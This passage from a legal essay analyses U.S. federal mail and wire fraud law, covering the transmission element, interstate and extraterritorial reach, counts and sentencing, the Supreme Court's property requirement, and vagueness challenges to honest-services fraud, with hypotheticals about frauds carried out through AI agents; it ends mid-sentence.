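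In 1994 Congress extended the mail fraud statute to private couriers. Federal Express had begun flying parcels overnight in 1973, but for the next 21 years a swindler who sent his brochures by courier was not using the mail. The statute covered only the post office, and courts could not extend it to a competitor. After Congress added "private or commercial interstate carrier", appeals courts held that the carrier must operate between states but the particular parcel need not leave the state.

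### What "wire" came to cover

Section 1343 has needed no similar amendment for a new device. Its first test involved an old one, the telephone. Phillip Rose had used an interstate call to carry out a fraud, and he argued that the statute covered only radio and telegraph messages because it does not contain the word "telephone". In *Phillip Rose, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1955), Judge Bratton accepted that Congress had mainly wanted to stop fraud by radio. But a telephone call sends sounds by wire, and he found nothing in the legislative history to suggest that Congress meant to exclude it. The Tenth Circuit affirmed the conviction.

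That reasoning already answered most of the later questions. A fax sends a picture of a page over a telephone line, a mobile phone transmits by radio, and an email is writing. The Congressional Research Service lists email alongside phone calls as an ordinary way to complete the offence. Appeals courts have upheld convictions for frauds that used each of these media, generally without treating the medium as a difficulty. The disputes over this element have been about whether the transmission helped to carry out the fraud and whether it crossed a border.

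### How closely the transmission must serve the fraud

Both statutes require the defendant to use the mail or a wire "for the purpose of executing" the scheme. The leading decisions all concern letters, but they also apply to emails.

In *Kann v. United States* (1944), officers of a munitions company had diverted its profits to themselves through a second company they controlled. They cashed or deposited cheques at local banks, which then posted them to the banks that had to pay them. The Supreme Court reversed the mail fraud convictions because the officers already had their money by the time the cheques were posted. The scheme had "reached fruition", and it made no difference to the officers how one bank collected from another.

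Ten years later, the Court reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. In *Pereira v. United States* (1954), a man charmed and married a wealthy widow, then persuaded her to put 35,000 dollars into a hotel deal that did not exist. She gave him a cheque drawn on a Los Angeles bank. He took it to a bank in El Paso, which posted it to California for collection, and once it had cleared he disappeared with the money and her car. Unlike the officers in *Kann*, he could not get the money until the cheque had been posted and cleared. The Court held that the mailing need not be essential to the plan if it is incidental to an essential part. The rule that a defendant "causes" any mailing he could reasonably foresee also comes from this decision.

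Rakoff points out that this rule is unusual. Foreseeability normally decides whether someone must pay damages for an accident, whereas criminal law usually requires that the defendant know about the forbidden act and intend it. And in mail fraud, the test links the defendant only to a letter, which may have contributed little to the fraud.

*Parr v. United States* (1960) concerned officials who controlled a Texas school district and stole its tax revenue. The prosecution relied largely on the tax bills the district had posted and the cheques taxpayers had posted back. State law required the district to collect taxes, and nobody alleged that it had inflated the bills to fund the theft. The Court held that these legally required letters were not part of executing the fraud. Two defendants had also bought petrol for themselves on the district's credit card, and the oil company later posted its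 invoices. As in *Kann*, the Court held that these mailings came too late to be part of executing the fraud.

The Court applied the same reasoning to a travelling card thief in *United States v. Maze* (1974). Thomas Maze took his roommate's bank card and car in Louisville and stayed in motels across several states, signing the roommate's name. The motels posted the sales slips to the bank in Louisville. The Court held, five to four, that these mailings were not closely enough related to Maze's scheme, because he already had what he wanted when he checked out. The slips determined only whether the motel, the bank or the roommate would bear the loss, and posting them made it more likely that the police would catch him. Chief Justice Burger dissented, calling the statute a first line of defence against new frauds. Ten years later, partly in response to *Maze*, Congress created a separate offence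 of bank fraud that does not require use of the mail or wires.

*Schmuck v. United States* (1989) greatly widened the range of mailings that could support a mail fraud charge. Wayne Schmuck bought used cars in Wisconsin, turned back their odometers and sold them to dealers at inflated prices. The dealers resold the cars and posted the title forms to the state. The forms contained no lie about the mileage, state law required them, and Schmuck already had his money when the dealers sent them. In all three respects his case resembled earlier ones that defendants had won. But he had been doing this for about fifteen years, and he depended on dealers who would stop buying from him if their customers could not get title to their cars. A bare majority therefore held that the forms helped to keep the scheme going. The Court also held that a mailing can count even if it helps investigators, because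 the test is whether it was part of the scheme "as conceived by the perpetrator at the time".

Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the statute punishes "mail fraud, not mail and fraud". He had a good argument from the earlier cases, since the officers in *Kann* had also cheated their company over a period of time. After *Schmuck*, a defendant's best argument on this element, that the fraud was already over, works mainly for one-off frauds. Even then it may fail if the defendant sent a message afterwards to reassure the victim. In *United States v. Sampson* (1962), salesmen had collected advance fees for services their company did not intend to provide, and the company then posted letters telling customers it was working on their applications. The Court held that letters designed to lull victims can be part of the fraud even if they are sent after the money has changed hands.

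Electronic payment has weakened the argument further. In *United States v. Jinian* (2013), a chief executive got his company to issue him cheques for money it did not owe him. When he deposited them, banks exchanged interstate electronic messages to clear them. The facts resembled those of *Kann*, except that the banks used wires instead of the mail. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless upheld the convictions because his fraud continued from one cheque to the next and would have failed if the cheques had stopped clearing.

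Maze would have little chance of winning today. The rule has not changed, but a motel now gets the card network's approval before handing over a key, so the transmission now comes before the fraud succeeds and makes it possible. Most purchases with a stolen card number work the same way, whether a person or an AI agent makes them.

### Proving that an internet message crossed a border

In older telephone cases, prosecutors could use the phone company's records to show where each end of the line was. An email between two people in Denver may pass through a server in Virginia or never leave Colorado, and often neither person knows which. Courts have disagreed about what prosecutors must prove in such cases.

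Many of the leading decisions come from child pornography cases, because the statutes in those cases used to require movement "in interstate or foreign commerce", much as section 1343 does. The First Circuit treats sending something over the internet as equivalent to moving it across state lines. In *United States v. Schaefer* (2007), the Tenth Circuit refused to assume this and overturned a conviction because prosecutors had shown only that the defendant used the internet. Congress responded in 2008 by extending the child pornography laws to anyone who uses a "means or facility" of interstate commerce, which covers the internet regardless of where a particular file travels. It did not add those words to the wire fraud statute.

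The Tenth Circuit has since made it fairly easy to prove in fraud cases that a transmission crossed a state line. Howard Kieffer passed himself off as a criminal defence lawyer and advertised on a website. In *United States v. Kieffer* (2012), he argued that the prosecution had not proved that the site's content crossed a state line to reach its readers. The court held that a jury could infer this from how the internet works and the fact that readers in different states had viewed the site. The disagreement therefore matters mainly when the sender and every recipient are in one state. Even then, a prosecutor can often resolve the question by asking the email provider where its servers are.

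AI agents will probably make such cases rarer still. Someone in Denver who uses a commercial agent to cheat his neighbour usually sends his instructions to a data centre and gets the agent's replies from it. If the data centre is in another state, those messages cross a state line even if the call to the neighbour does not. A court would still have to find that the messages helped to execute the fraud, but an instruction to carry it out seems an easy case under *Pereira*.

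### Schemes run from abroad

The 1956 amendment plainly covers a call from a foreign country to a victim in the United States. It is less clear how much of a fraud can take place abroad before the statute stops applying, because courts presume that a statute applies only to conduct inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise.

In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the defendants telephoned from New York to order cheap liquor in Maryland, then smuggled it into Canada to avoid Canadian taxes. The victim was the Canadian government. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions and denied that it was applying the statute abroad, since the defendants had carried out their scheme by telephone inside the United States. It added that because the statute covers "foreign commerce", Congress surely did not have only domestic concerns in mind.

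Appeals courts have drawn different conclusions from that remark. The Second Circuit held in *European Community v. RJR Nabisco* (2014) that a general reference to foreign commerce is not enough to show that the statute applies to conduct abroad. The Third Circuit held in *United States v. Georgiou* (2015) that the statute applies to such conduct.

The difference is smaller in practice because courts that confine the statute to domestic conduct usually look at where the wire was used rather than where the schemer was. *United States v. Hussain* (2020) concerned the finance chief of Autonomy, a British software company that had falsified its accounts before Hewlett-Packard bought it for about 11 billion dollars. Although most of the deception took place in Britain, the Ninth Circuit considered the case domestic because Hussain had used communications to and from California to carry it out.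 The Second Circuit applied a somewhat stricter test in *Bascuñán v. Elsaca* (2019), requiring the American mailing or wire to be a core component of the scheme and not merely incidental to it.

If a gang in Southeast Asia directs an AI agent to telephone a bookkeeper in Indiana, the scheme satisfies both tests. If the same gang defrauds a victim in Singapore and one message happens to pass through a server in Oregon, the Second Circuit's test would probably exclude the case, but the Ninth Circuit's might not.

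Having jurisdiction over the gang does not bring its members to court. Extradition treaties commonly covered fraud, but Rakoff reported in 1980 that some fugitive swindlers had successfully argued that American courts themselves described the charge as misusing the mail rather than as fraud. Many later treaties require the other country to disregard elements that merely give American federal courts jurisdiction. The gang's home country may still refuse or be unable to arrest anyone, and a new offence that names AI would meet the same difficulty.

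### Three letters, forty calls and ten thousand messages

Each mailing or transmission is a separate count because sending it is the act that the statutes punish. In *Badders*, the Supreme Court upheld concurrent five-year terms for seven letters, one for each letter, and a fine of $1,000 for each. In conspiracy, by contrast, the crime is the agreement, so one agreement is one count however many acts the conspirators commit to further it. Bank fraud falls between the two because Congress made it a crime to "execute" a scheme, and courts count the executions.

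Suppose a man takes $400,000 from five investors by selling them shares in a solar farm that does not exist. He could meet them in person and mail three letters, make 40 interstate telephone calls, or have an AI agent send 10,000 individual messages across state lines. In all three cases the same five people pay, and each communication helps to execute the scheme.

| How he worked | Possible counts | Combined maximum | Range under the 2024 sentencing guidelines |
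|---|---|---|---|
| 3 letters | 3 | 60 years | 30 to 37 months |
| 40 calls | 40 | 800 years | 30 to 37 months |
| 10,000 messages | 10,000 | 200,000 years | 37 to 46 months |

The last column comes from the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which a judge must calculate and consider but need not follow. They group the counts of a single fraud and score the offence mainly by the money involved. The man's offence starts at level 7, and the loss adds 12 levels, for a total of 19. For someone with little or no criminal record, the range at that level is 30 to 37 months, before any reduction for pleading guilty or for a clean record.

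The sentencing guidelines add two offence levels for mass-marketing, even if the marketing is unsophisticated. In *United States v. Pirello* (2001), the Ninth Circuit upheld this increase for a man who had placed four classified advertisements on the internet for computers that he never delivered. The increase stays at two levels whether the solicitation reaches a thousand people or a million.

The number of messages can affect the sentence much more through the size of the loss. The guidelines use the loss the defendant intended if it is larger than the loss he caused. If the prosecution could prove that the man hoped to take 10 million dollars from the people his agent contacted, the loss would add 20 levels instead of 12, and the range would rise to between 87 and 108 months. In an insurance fraud that the Congressional Research Service describes, the conspirators claimed about 5.8 million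 dollars and received about 2.1 million. The amount claimed added 18 levels, compared with four for having more than 50 victims, and the defendant received 14 years.

Prosecutors would not charge 10,000 counts, because a jury would have to find the elements of each one. They normally choose a sample, such as one clear message to each victim. The number of counts still affects the maximum sentence. When the guidelines call for more than 20 years, the judge can impose consecutive terms for several counts, which is how Bernard Madoff received 150 years in 2009 on 11 counts of various crimes. A prosecutor who can threaten many counts may also have more leverage in plea negotiations, though in a fraud of 400,000 dollars a competent defence lawyer would know that a sentence of 200,000 years is unrealistic. The only penalty that rises strictly with the number of convictions is a fee of 100 dollars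 per felony count, so the man would owe a million dollars on 10,000 counts.

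## What the Supreme Court has counted as fraud: money, property and information

Whether a scheme counts as mail or wire fraud can depend on what the swindler was trying to get. By the early 1980s, federal appeals courts no longer insisted on money or property. They upheld convictions for cheating voters of a fair election, as in the ballot-stuffing case *States*, and for cheating citizens of honest government. In *United States v. Condolon* (1979), the court upheld the conviction of a man who had set up a bogus talent agency to seduce women.

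These courts relied on the word "or" in the mail fraud statute, which since 1909 has covered schemes "to defraud, or for obtaining money or property" by false statements. They read "to defraud" as a separate offence that did not require a scheme to get money from anyone.

### Kentucky's insurance commissions

Seven Supreme Court justices rejected that reading in *McNally v. United States* (1987). Howard Hunt, who chaired Kentucky's Democratic Party in the 1970s, had practical control over which agency arranged the state's insurance for injured workers. He let the Wombwell agency keep the business as long as it shared its commissions above 50,000 dollars a year with other agencies he named. Over four years Wombwell passed on 851,000 dollars. About 200,000 of it went to a company that Hunt had set up with James Gray, who became a senior state official. Charles McNally owned the company on paper.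 The jury that convicted Gray and McNally had been instructed that it could find a scheme to defraud in the failure to disclose these interests in the company.

The Court reversed because the jury could convict without finding that Kentucky had lost any money or property. The state would have paid a premium through some agency anyway, and the commissions came from the insurance companies. The majority thought Congress had added the second phrase in 1909 only to make clear that false promises count, so "money or property" applies to the whole offence. It also relied on the ordinary meaning of "defraud" and on the principle that courts choose the harsher of two rational readings only when Congress has spoken clearly.

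Its historical evidence was thinner, since it relied partly on Representative Farnsworth's speech, which was about the lottery ban.

Justice John Paul Stevens noted in dissent that another federal law punishes conspiracies to "defraud the United States", and that the Court had long applied it to schemes that cost the government nothing. The majority replied that the conspiracy law protects the government as such, while the mail fraud statute protects individuals' property. Stevens also argued that Congress wanted to keep every kind of fraud out of the mail. That argument was stronger before 1909, when the statute still referred to misuse of the post office.

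Congress responded in 1988 by restoring the right to honest services, but not the other lost rights, such as privacy or a fair election.

### A newspaper column as property

Less than five months after *McNally*, the Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that property can be intangible. R. Foster Winans, a defendant in the case, co-wrote a *Wall Street Journal* column that could move the price of the shares it discussed. The newspaper's rules made the column's contents confidential until publication, but Winans told two stockbrokers what was coming, and they traded on it.

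Although the newspaper lost no money, the Court held unanimously that Winans had taken its property, because a business has a right to the exclusive use of its confidential information. According to *Tangible versus Intangible Property Rights*, an archived Department of Justice manual for federal prosecutors, the statutes therefore protect intangible property, such as business secrets, but not intangible rights that are not property, such as the right to good government.

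In *Hush!*, Coffee (1988) objected that the Court had in effect treated leaking a secret as embezzlement, which most trade secret legislation did not do. The objection has some force, because an embezzler deprives his employer of money, while the *Journal* still had its column and published it as planned.

Courts have since disagreed about which secrets count as property. Nathaniel Chastain chose which digital artworks the trading site OpenSea would feature on its home page, and he bought some before the public knew. In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), the Second Circuit overturned his conviction because the judge had let the jury treat this information as property even if it had no commercial value to OpenSea. The same court had held in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022) that a health agency's unpublished plans for payment rates were not property, since the agency's interest in them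 was regulatory. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Supreme Court's Recent Interpretation of Wire Fraud* argues instead that the Supreme Court's recent decisions confirm that government secrets are property.

### Licences, taxes and traffic lanes

The prosecution in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) also failed because the interest at stake was regulatory. Carl Cleveland, a New Orleans lawyer, helped a truck-stop owner apply for a licence to run video poker machines. The application named his client's adult children as the only owners of the business. Prosecutors said it did so because Cleveland and his client had tax and financial problems that might have kept them from getting the licence. Cleveland was sentenced to just over ten years for mail fraud and other crimes that depended on it.

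The Supreme Court held that what a swindler obtains must be property in the victim's hands. A licence may be valuable to its holder, but until the state issues it, it is only an exercise of the power to regulate. The government pointed out that Louisiana earned a good deal from video poker, but the truck stop had paid everything it owed, more than 1.2 million dollars in three years. The government also compared the state to a company choosing who may run its franchises. The Court answered that a franchisor owns something it could sell, such as a brand, while Louisiana had put no labour or capital at risk. It added that the government's theory would have made lies on many kinds of state and local forms federal crimes without clear instruction from Congress.

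In *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005), the case of the liquor smugglers who telephoned Maryland, the Court held by contrast, by five votes to four, that the tax they evaded was Canada's property. A right to collect money has long counted as property, and the evasion left Canada short of that money. The defendants invoked an old common-law rule that courts do not enforce another country's tax laws. The Supreme Court later explained that this rule had not clearly barred such a prosecution, so there was no reason to read an exception into the statute.

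In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Court unanimously reversed the convictions of Bridget Kelly, an aide to New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, and William Baroni, an official of the agency that ran the George Washington Bridge. In September 2013, Christie's allies caused four days of traffic jams by cutting the lanes reserved for the town of Fort Lee at the bridge from three to one. They wanted to punish the town's mayor for refusing to support Christie's re-election, and they pretended to be conducting a traffic study. The Court held that deciding which drivers may use which lane is regulation, so reallocating the lanes did not take property from the agency. The agency had also paid employees to carry out the sham study. Their paid time was property, but the scheme's aim was not to obtain it. The Court explained that the outcome would be different if a mayor tricked city workers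 into renovating his daughter's house.

### The right to control one's assets

In *McNally* the Court had remarked in passing that the jury was not asked whether Kentucky had lost "control over how its money was spent". Lower courts, above all the Second Circuit in New York, developed this remark into a theory of property. They reasoned that an owner has a right to decide what to do with his assets, and that he cannot decide sensibly without accurate information. A person who withholds economically valuable information from him therefore deprives him of property, on this theory, even if he loses nothing else.

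Louis Ciminelli's construction company won a 750-million-dollar project in Buffalo after he and a board member of the non-profit in charge arranged for the tender documents to favour it. At trial, prosecutors relied only on the right-to-control theory, which treats depriving someone of valuable economic information as fraud. On 11 May 2023, the Supreme Court voted nine to zero to reverse in *Ciminelli v. United States*, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the law had not traditionally recognised such information as property. He added that Congress had revived only honest-services fraud after *McNally*, and that the theory could cover almost any deception, since almost all deception keeps valuable information from someone.

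By then even the government conceded that the Second Circuit's statement of the theory went too far. In *Court narrows scope of federal wire fraud statutes*, Kwok places the decision in a decades-long line of narrowing rulings and notes that its exact consequences for Ciminelli were less clear. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that the Court was not deciding whether prosecutors could retry him on another theory.

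### How much of it *Kousisis* restored

Two years later, in *Kousisis*, the Court accepted another theory, fraudulent inducement, under which a person commits fraud by using a material lie to get someone to hand over money or property in a deal. Stamatios Kousisis's company had promised to buy about $6.4 million worth of supplies from a disadvantaged business, but used that business only to pass invoices along.

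The Supreme Court began with the word "obtain". A person can obtain something while paying for it, as a collector does who buys a sculpture for a six-figure price. The Court then looked at the common law, which required a victim suing for damages to show a financial loss but generally did not require this of a prosecutor charging false pretences. In a Maine case of 1840, a man traded away a horse by falsely saying it was one called "the Charley". The court upheld the guilty verdict even though he claimed that the horse was just as good. *Kelly* did not help the defendants either, because Kousisis wanted the money, and the harm to the state's policy on disadvantaged businesses was a by-product.

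Kousisis argued that fraudulent inducement was the right-to-control theory under another name. The Court replied that the old theory protected information, while fraudulent inducement protects money and property. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) suggests that, on facts like Ciminelli's, the distinction may be mostly theoretical. If prosecutors had told the jury that Ciminelli lied to get the contract money, rather than that he deprived the non-profit of information, his conviction might have survived.

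The same is true of many older cases. NYU's *Supreme Court Repudiates "Right-to-Control" Theory Under the Federal Wire Fraud Statute* cites *United States v. O'Garro*, in which the court upheld a conviction on the right-to-control theory even though the victim had sent the defendant's company $250,000. Prosecutors could probably have charged that as ordinary fraud.

But the two theories do not cover all the same cases. The right-to-control theory took shape in *United States v. Wallach* (1991), in which the defendants were accused of hiding a company's payments from its shareholders, who do not hand anything over if they merely keep their shares.

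| Scheme | Right to control, before 2023 | Fraudulent inducement, after *Kousisis* |
|---|---|---|
| Rigging a tender to win a building contract (*Ciminelli*) | Fraud | Probably fraud, if the jury finds lies told to get the contract money |
| An executive hides that he takes a share of the fees his employer pays a broker | Fraud | Possibly fraud, if hiding it counts as a material deception |
| Hiding a company's payments from its shareholders (*Wallach*) | Fraud | Probably not, unless the lie led them to buy or sell |
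| Lying to get a gaming licence (*Cleveland*) | Not fraud | Not fraud |

*Kousisis* therefore restored most of the rejected theory's reach over commercial deals in which the victim pays, but little of it elsewhere. Prosecutors must also show that the lie was material to the deal, and the justices disagreed about how much this requirement protects defendants. Thomas joined the majority but doubted that Kousisis's lie was material. The bridge-repair contracts ran to more than a thousand pages but did not require the state to withhold payment if a contractor broke the rule on disadvantaged businesses.

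Justice Neil Gorsuch would have required proof that the victim did not get what the defendant promised, as well as proof that the lie was material. He gave the example of a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction, looks after the children very well and collects her pay. Her lie would matter to any reasonable parent, so on the majority's approach she seems to have committed wire fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the Court did not need to discuss such cases, because Kousisis had not delivered everything he promised.

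In *U.S. v. Garza*, a federal court in Texas dismissed wire fraud charges on other grounds, in a case over an alleged $1 billion tax shelter. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Wire Fraud Ruling May Upend White Collar Enforcement* expect the court's constitutional reasoning to matter in other fields that have specialised statutes. So far this is only one trial court's decision, but if other courts adopted its reasoning, a detailed law on AI fraud might give defendants a new argument against charges under the general wire fraud statute.

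### The kind of case that reaches the Supreme Court

In these seven decisions, the justices argued mainly about what the defendant was trying to get and whom it belonged to. No outcome depended on whether the defendants used paper or electronics. An insurer posted a cheque in *McNally*, the poker licence forms went by mail, the smugglers used a telephone, and Kousisis's bids went through an online portal. Only *Carpenter* required much discussion of the link between the medium and the fraud. Winans argued that the *Journal* would have gone out to its readers anyway, and the Court answered that his scheme could not work unless it did.

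The defendants were a party boss's associates, a journalist, a lawyer, some smugglers, a governor's aide, a developer and a painting contractor. The Court chooses its cases, usually to settle a disagreement among the appeals courts, so it hears the fraud cases that are hardest to classify. A man who empties a pensioner's bank account with a cloned voice has no serious argument about property to bring to the Court and is far more likely to plead guilty.

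The seven decisions are therefore good evidence of where the limits lie, but not of how often swindlers escape because of them. The Court ruled for the defendants in four of the seven, and the property requirement surely defeats a far smaller share of ordinary prosecutions.

### Money, passwords, voices and computing time

Most AI frauds that people worry about are attempts to get money, and money is property under all these cases. The remaining doubt concerns victims who receive what they paid for. Suppose an applicant uses a deepfake to pass a video interview under a false name, then does the job well for a year. Her wages are money, and she obtained them by a lie that most employers would consider important. But in *United States v. Guertin* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that an employee's lies do not deprive the employer of property if it still gets the work it bargained for. *Kousisis*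 weakens that decision but does not clearly overrule it. The majority called the crucial footnote essential to the holding, while Gorsuch dismissed it as a remark the case did not require.

It is harder to say whether login credentials count as property. Suppose an AI agent phones a company's staff, poses as the IT help desk and collects their passwords. If the person behind it wants to drain the company's account, the scheme's object is money, so it does not matter whether a password is property. In *Shaw v. United States* (2016), a bank fraud case, the defendant had used a customer's account numbers to move money out of the account. He argued that he had meant to cheat only the customer, but the Court held that the bank also had property rights in the deposits.

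Whether the password counts as property matters if he wants nothing else, perhaps because he plans to sell the list. A prosecutor would cite *Carpenter*, since a company's passwords are confidential and useful only while they remain so. But under *Chastain* the information needs commercial value to its owner, and a company does not sell its passwords as the *Journal* sold its column. The price criminals pay for the list doesn't settle the matter, because *Cleveland* requires property in the victim's hands. It is even more doubtful that a private person's email password is property. In *United States v. Lauderman* (1978), the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction for obtaining confidential personal information by deceit, but Stevens listed that case among those resting on the intangible rights the majority was rejecting. Prosecutors have separate federal offences for trafficking in passwords,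 so the gap matters less in practice.

A person's voice or likeness is the weakest candidate for property. The man in Ohio did not have to deceive the building firm's owner to get recordings of the owner's voice, and he used deception only to take the firm's money. Even if he had tricked the owner into a long phone call to record him, it is unclear whether he would have obtained property. Some states treat voice and likeness as property, as Tennessee does expressly by statute. Others protect them mainly as privacy or dignity interests. The Supreme Court requires a traditional property interest, and courts have recognised a "right of publicity" under that name only since 1953, a year after Congress passed the wire fraud statute.

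A professional voice actor has a better claim. If a studio hires her to read an audiobook while secretly planning to sell a clone of her voice, it has lied to obtain her labour and the use of her voice, which she normally licenses for a fee. Putting someone's face into a sexual deepfake does them a worse injury but takes no property from them, so wire fraud is probably the wrong charge.

Free use of a paid computing service is probably property. In *Kelly* the Supreme Court accepted that employees' paid time can be the object of a property fraud, and it is hard to see why a company's processors should differ. The company has also invested capital and sells the service on a market, unlike Louisiana with its poker licences. *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977) supports the opposite view, but it concerned larceny, which is narrower than fraud. Virginia's highest court threw out the conviction of a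 graduate student who had used a university computer without permission, because computer time was not something a person could carry away.

The argument is easiest when the company charges for the computing. Someone who runs up a $40,000 bill under a false identity and never intends to pay has cheated the company of money it is owed, much as the smugglers cheated Canada of taxes. The case is less clear against someone who opens a hundred accounts under invented names to collect free trials, because the company charges nobody for a trial. A prosecutor would have to argue that the computing itself was the property, but under *Kousisis* would not have to prove that the company lost money.

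A customer might also pay full price but lie about who or where he is to get a service the company would otherwise refuse him. In *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992), the defendant bought American equipment at full price while hiding that it was going to the Soviet bloc. The Ninth Circuit reversed his wire fraud convictions because the sellers had received their money and had no property interest in where the goods ended up. After *Kousisis*, paying in full is no longer a defence. The customer could still argue that the company lost only its power to choose its customers, but the prosecutor would answer that the customer wanted the computing and lied to get it.

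## The charge that the fraud statutes are vague, and the replies

Critics have long called the mail and wire fraud statutes vague. This is a constitutional objection, because the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a person's liberty without due process. Under the usual test, which Justice Antonin Scalia (2010) set out in *Skilling v. United States*, a criminal law is void if an ordinary person cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is so "standardless" that it invites arbitrary enforcement. A prosecutor cannot make such a law valid by writing a more precise indictment.

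The rule of lenity is a milder remedy. If real doubt remains about which of two readings of a criminal statute is right, the court chooses the one that favours the defendant, and the statute survives. Gordon (2025), in *The Crime of Being Immoral, Part 4*, distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. "Cool" is ambiguous because it can mean fashionable or slightly cold, and the context usually shows which. "Tall" is vague because no clear line separates tall people from everyone else. Lenity helps with ambiguous terms, but when a term is vague, a court must either draw a line or give up on the term. Gordon thinks "scheme to defraud" is vague.

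A law is not void merely because it is unclear in borderline cases. A seven-foot person is tall wherever the line between tall and short falls. Similarly, courts generally won't let a defendant whose own conduct is clearly criminal argue that the law is unclear for other people.

The charge of vagueness often covers four separate complaints. One is that people cannot tell what the law forbids. When the Supreme Court heard argument on honest services fraud in 2009, Justice Stephen Breyer imagined an employee who reads the *Racing Form* instead of working. Connor (2010) reports his worry that the law might make criminals of "100 million workers".

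Another complaint is that prosecutors can choose whom to charge, but they can do that even under a clear law. Drivers understand speed limits, yet so many exceed them that the police choose whom to ticket.

Critics also object that federal law displaces state law. Bruce Weyhrauch, an Alaska legislator, faced federal charges for hiding a conflict of interest involving an oil services company, although Stanford Law School notes that Alaska law apparently did not require him to disclose it. Finally, critics complain that prosecutors turn civil wrongs, such as a broken contract or a misleading sales pitch, into crimes.

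### The right to honest services

The complaint about notice has succeeded most against honest services fraud. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Percoco v. United States* (2023), the theory apparently began with a 1941 case, and by 1987 every federal appeals court had accepted it. A typical case involved a bribe. If a contractor bribes a mayor and then builds a road at the market price, the city loses the mayor's loyal judgement even though it may lose no money.

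The courts agreed about bribes but about little else. Scalia collected their disagreements:

| Question | Some courts | Other courts |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the duty to be honest come from? | State or federal law | General principles of loyalty |
| Must an employee use his position for his own gain? | Yes | No |
| Must the victim suffer a loss? | Yes | No |
| Is it enough that an employee hid a kickback from a supplier? | Yes | Only if he knew that what he hid put his employer's business at risk |

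Some judges described the duty so broadly that it covered most of ethics. One opinion condemned conduct that fell short of "moral uprightness, of fundamental honesty, fair play and right dealing". In *United States v. Margiotta* (1982), the Second Circuit extended the duty to a Republican Party chairman on Long Island who held no elective office, because he dominated the local government. The court admitted that it had no precise test for when a private person owes the public this duty.

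The Supreme Court rejected all this in *McNally* in 1987 and told Congress to speak more clearly if it wanted to protect more than property. Congress answered in 1988 with section 1346 of Title 18, a single 28-word sentence that extends "scheme or artifice to defraud" to schemes "to deprive another of the intangible right of honest services". It does not identify who owes honest services or what makes them dishonest. Scalia complained in *Sorich v. United States* in 2009 that prosecutors had used the section against a "staggeringly broad swath" of behaviour.

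The Court took up the problem in 2010 in three cases. The best known concerned Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron. Prosecutors said he had deprived the company and its shareholders of his honest services by helping to misrepresent its finances, but they did not allege that anyone had bribed him. The Congressional Research Service's *Deprivation of Honest Services as a Basis for Federal Mail and Wire Fraud Convictions* explains that Skilling wanted the Court to limit the offence to cases involving private gain, the newspaper executive Conrad Black to cases involving foreseeable harm, and Weyhrauch to cases involving a breach of state law. The government was also inconsistent about the statute's scope. Reason's *Now We Know What Honest Services Fraud Is (Sort Of)* recalls Scalia's remark at the argument that if the Justice Department could not work out what the statute covered,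 he did not see how the average citizen could.

Six justices saved the statute by narrowing it to bribes and kickbacks. They reasoned that Congress, by writing "*the* intangible right of honest services", must have meant the doctrine as it stood before *McNally*, and that the core of that doctrine was bribery. They refused to include officials and employees who merely hid a financial interest, because the earlier decisions on such cases were inconsistent. The majority said that courts must adopt a limiting interpretation if one is fairly possible, and it also relied on lenity (Blackman, *Instant Analysis*, 2010). It saw "no significant risk" of arbitrary prosecutions, since other federal laws already define bribes and kickbacks (JURIST, *Supreme Court limits scope of ‘honest service’ doctrine in Enron, Conrad Black cases*, 2010).

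Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas and for the most part by Justice Anthony Kennedy, would have reversed because section 1346 was vague. He agreed that Congress meant to revive the old doctrine, but said that it had covered much more than bribery and that no court, before *McNally* or since, had limited it in this way. He therefore called the majority's reading "not interpretation but invention", and said that inventing crimes is the job of Congress. He added that the new rule still left open who owes the duty, including whether it bound only public officials or company executives too.

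Scalia had the stronger historical argument, since the majority could not name a single earlier decision that adopted its rule. But his objection is mainly about which branch of government should write criminal law. The majority's answer on fair notice is quite good, because an official who sells a decision for cash is unlikely to be surprised that this is a crime. The ruling also helped Skilling less than it might seem, because the conspiracy charge against him rested on securities fraud as well. In 2011 an appeals court upheld that conviction because the evidence of securities fraud was overwhelming.

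*Percoco* raised the question of who owes the duty again. Joseph Percoco, a senior aide to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, left his job for eight months in 2014 to run Cuomo's re-election campaign. During that time a property developer paid him 35,000 dollars for help with a state agency, which required the developer to sign an agreement with local unions before receiving state funding. A few days before returning to his old job, Percoco phoned an official at the agency, and the next day the agency dropped the requirement.

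The trial judge based his jury instructions on *Margiotta*. Under them, Percoco could owe the public honest services as a private citizen if he had "dominated and controlled" any government business and officials had relied on him because of a special relationship. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this test could not support the conviction. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that it was too vague, since it might cover a successful lobbyist or an old friend whose advice a governor nearly always takes. He also rejected Percoco's claim that a private citizen can never owe such a duty, because someone the government has authorised to act for it, for example, does.

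Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas, thought no instruction could have cured the problem, because "no one knows what 'honest-services fraud' encompasses". The Court had ruled out one answer without supplying another. In his view, Congress had in effect left judges to define the crime.

*Percoco* confirms Scalia's prediction in *Skilling* that limiting honest-services fraud to bribes would not settle who owes the duty. But both decisions concern the right to honest services, which Congress added in 1988 without defining it. The Supreme Court has never held that the older offence of cheating someone out of money or property is void for vagueness.

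### When a lie to a customer is a crime

Even when the object of a scheme is plainly money, it can be hard to tell a crime from a civil wrong. In *United States of America v. Moshe Porat* (2023), Judge Chung of the Third Circuit upheld the wire fraud conviction of a former dean of Temple University's business school. Porat and two employees had sent false data to *U.S. News & World Report*, including a claim that every student on the online MBA programme had taken the standard admission test. The programme ranked first in the country for four years in a row. The government estimated that the extra students who enrolled on it and on the part-time programme paid nearly 40 million dollars in tuition. Porat argued that they had received the education they paid for, but Chung replied that the jury could regard the value of a highly ranked degree as part of the bargain.

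Judge Krause agreed but wrote separately, because she worried that prosecutors would use the fraud statutes "to regulate good morals and business ethics". She drew three conditions from earlier cases:

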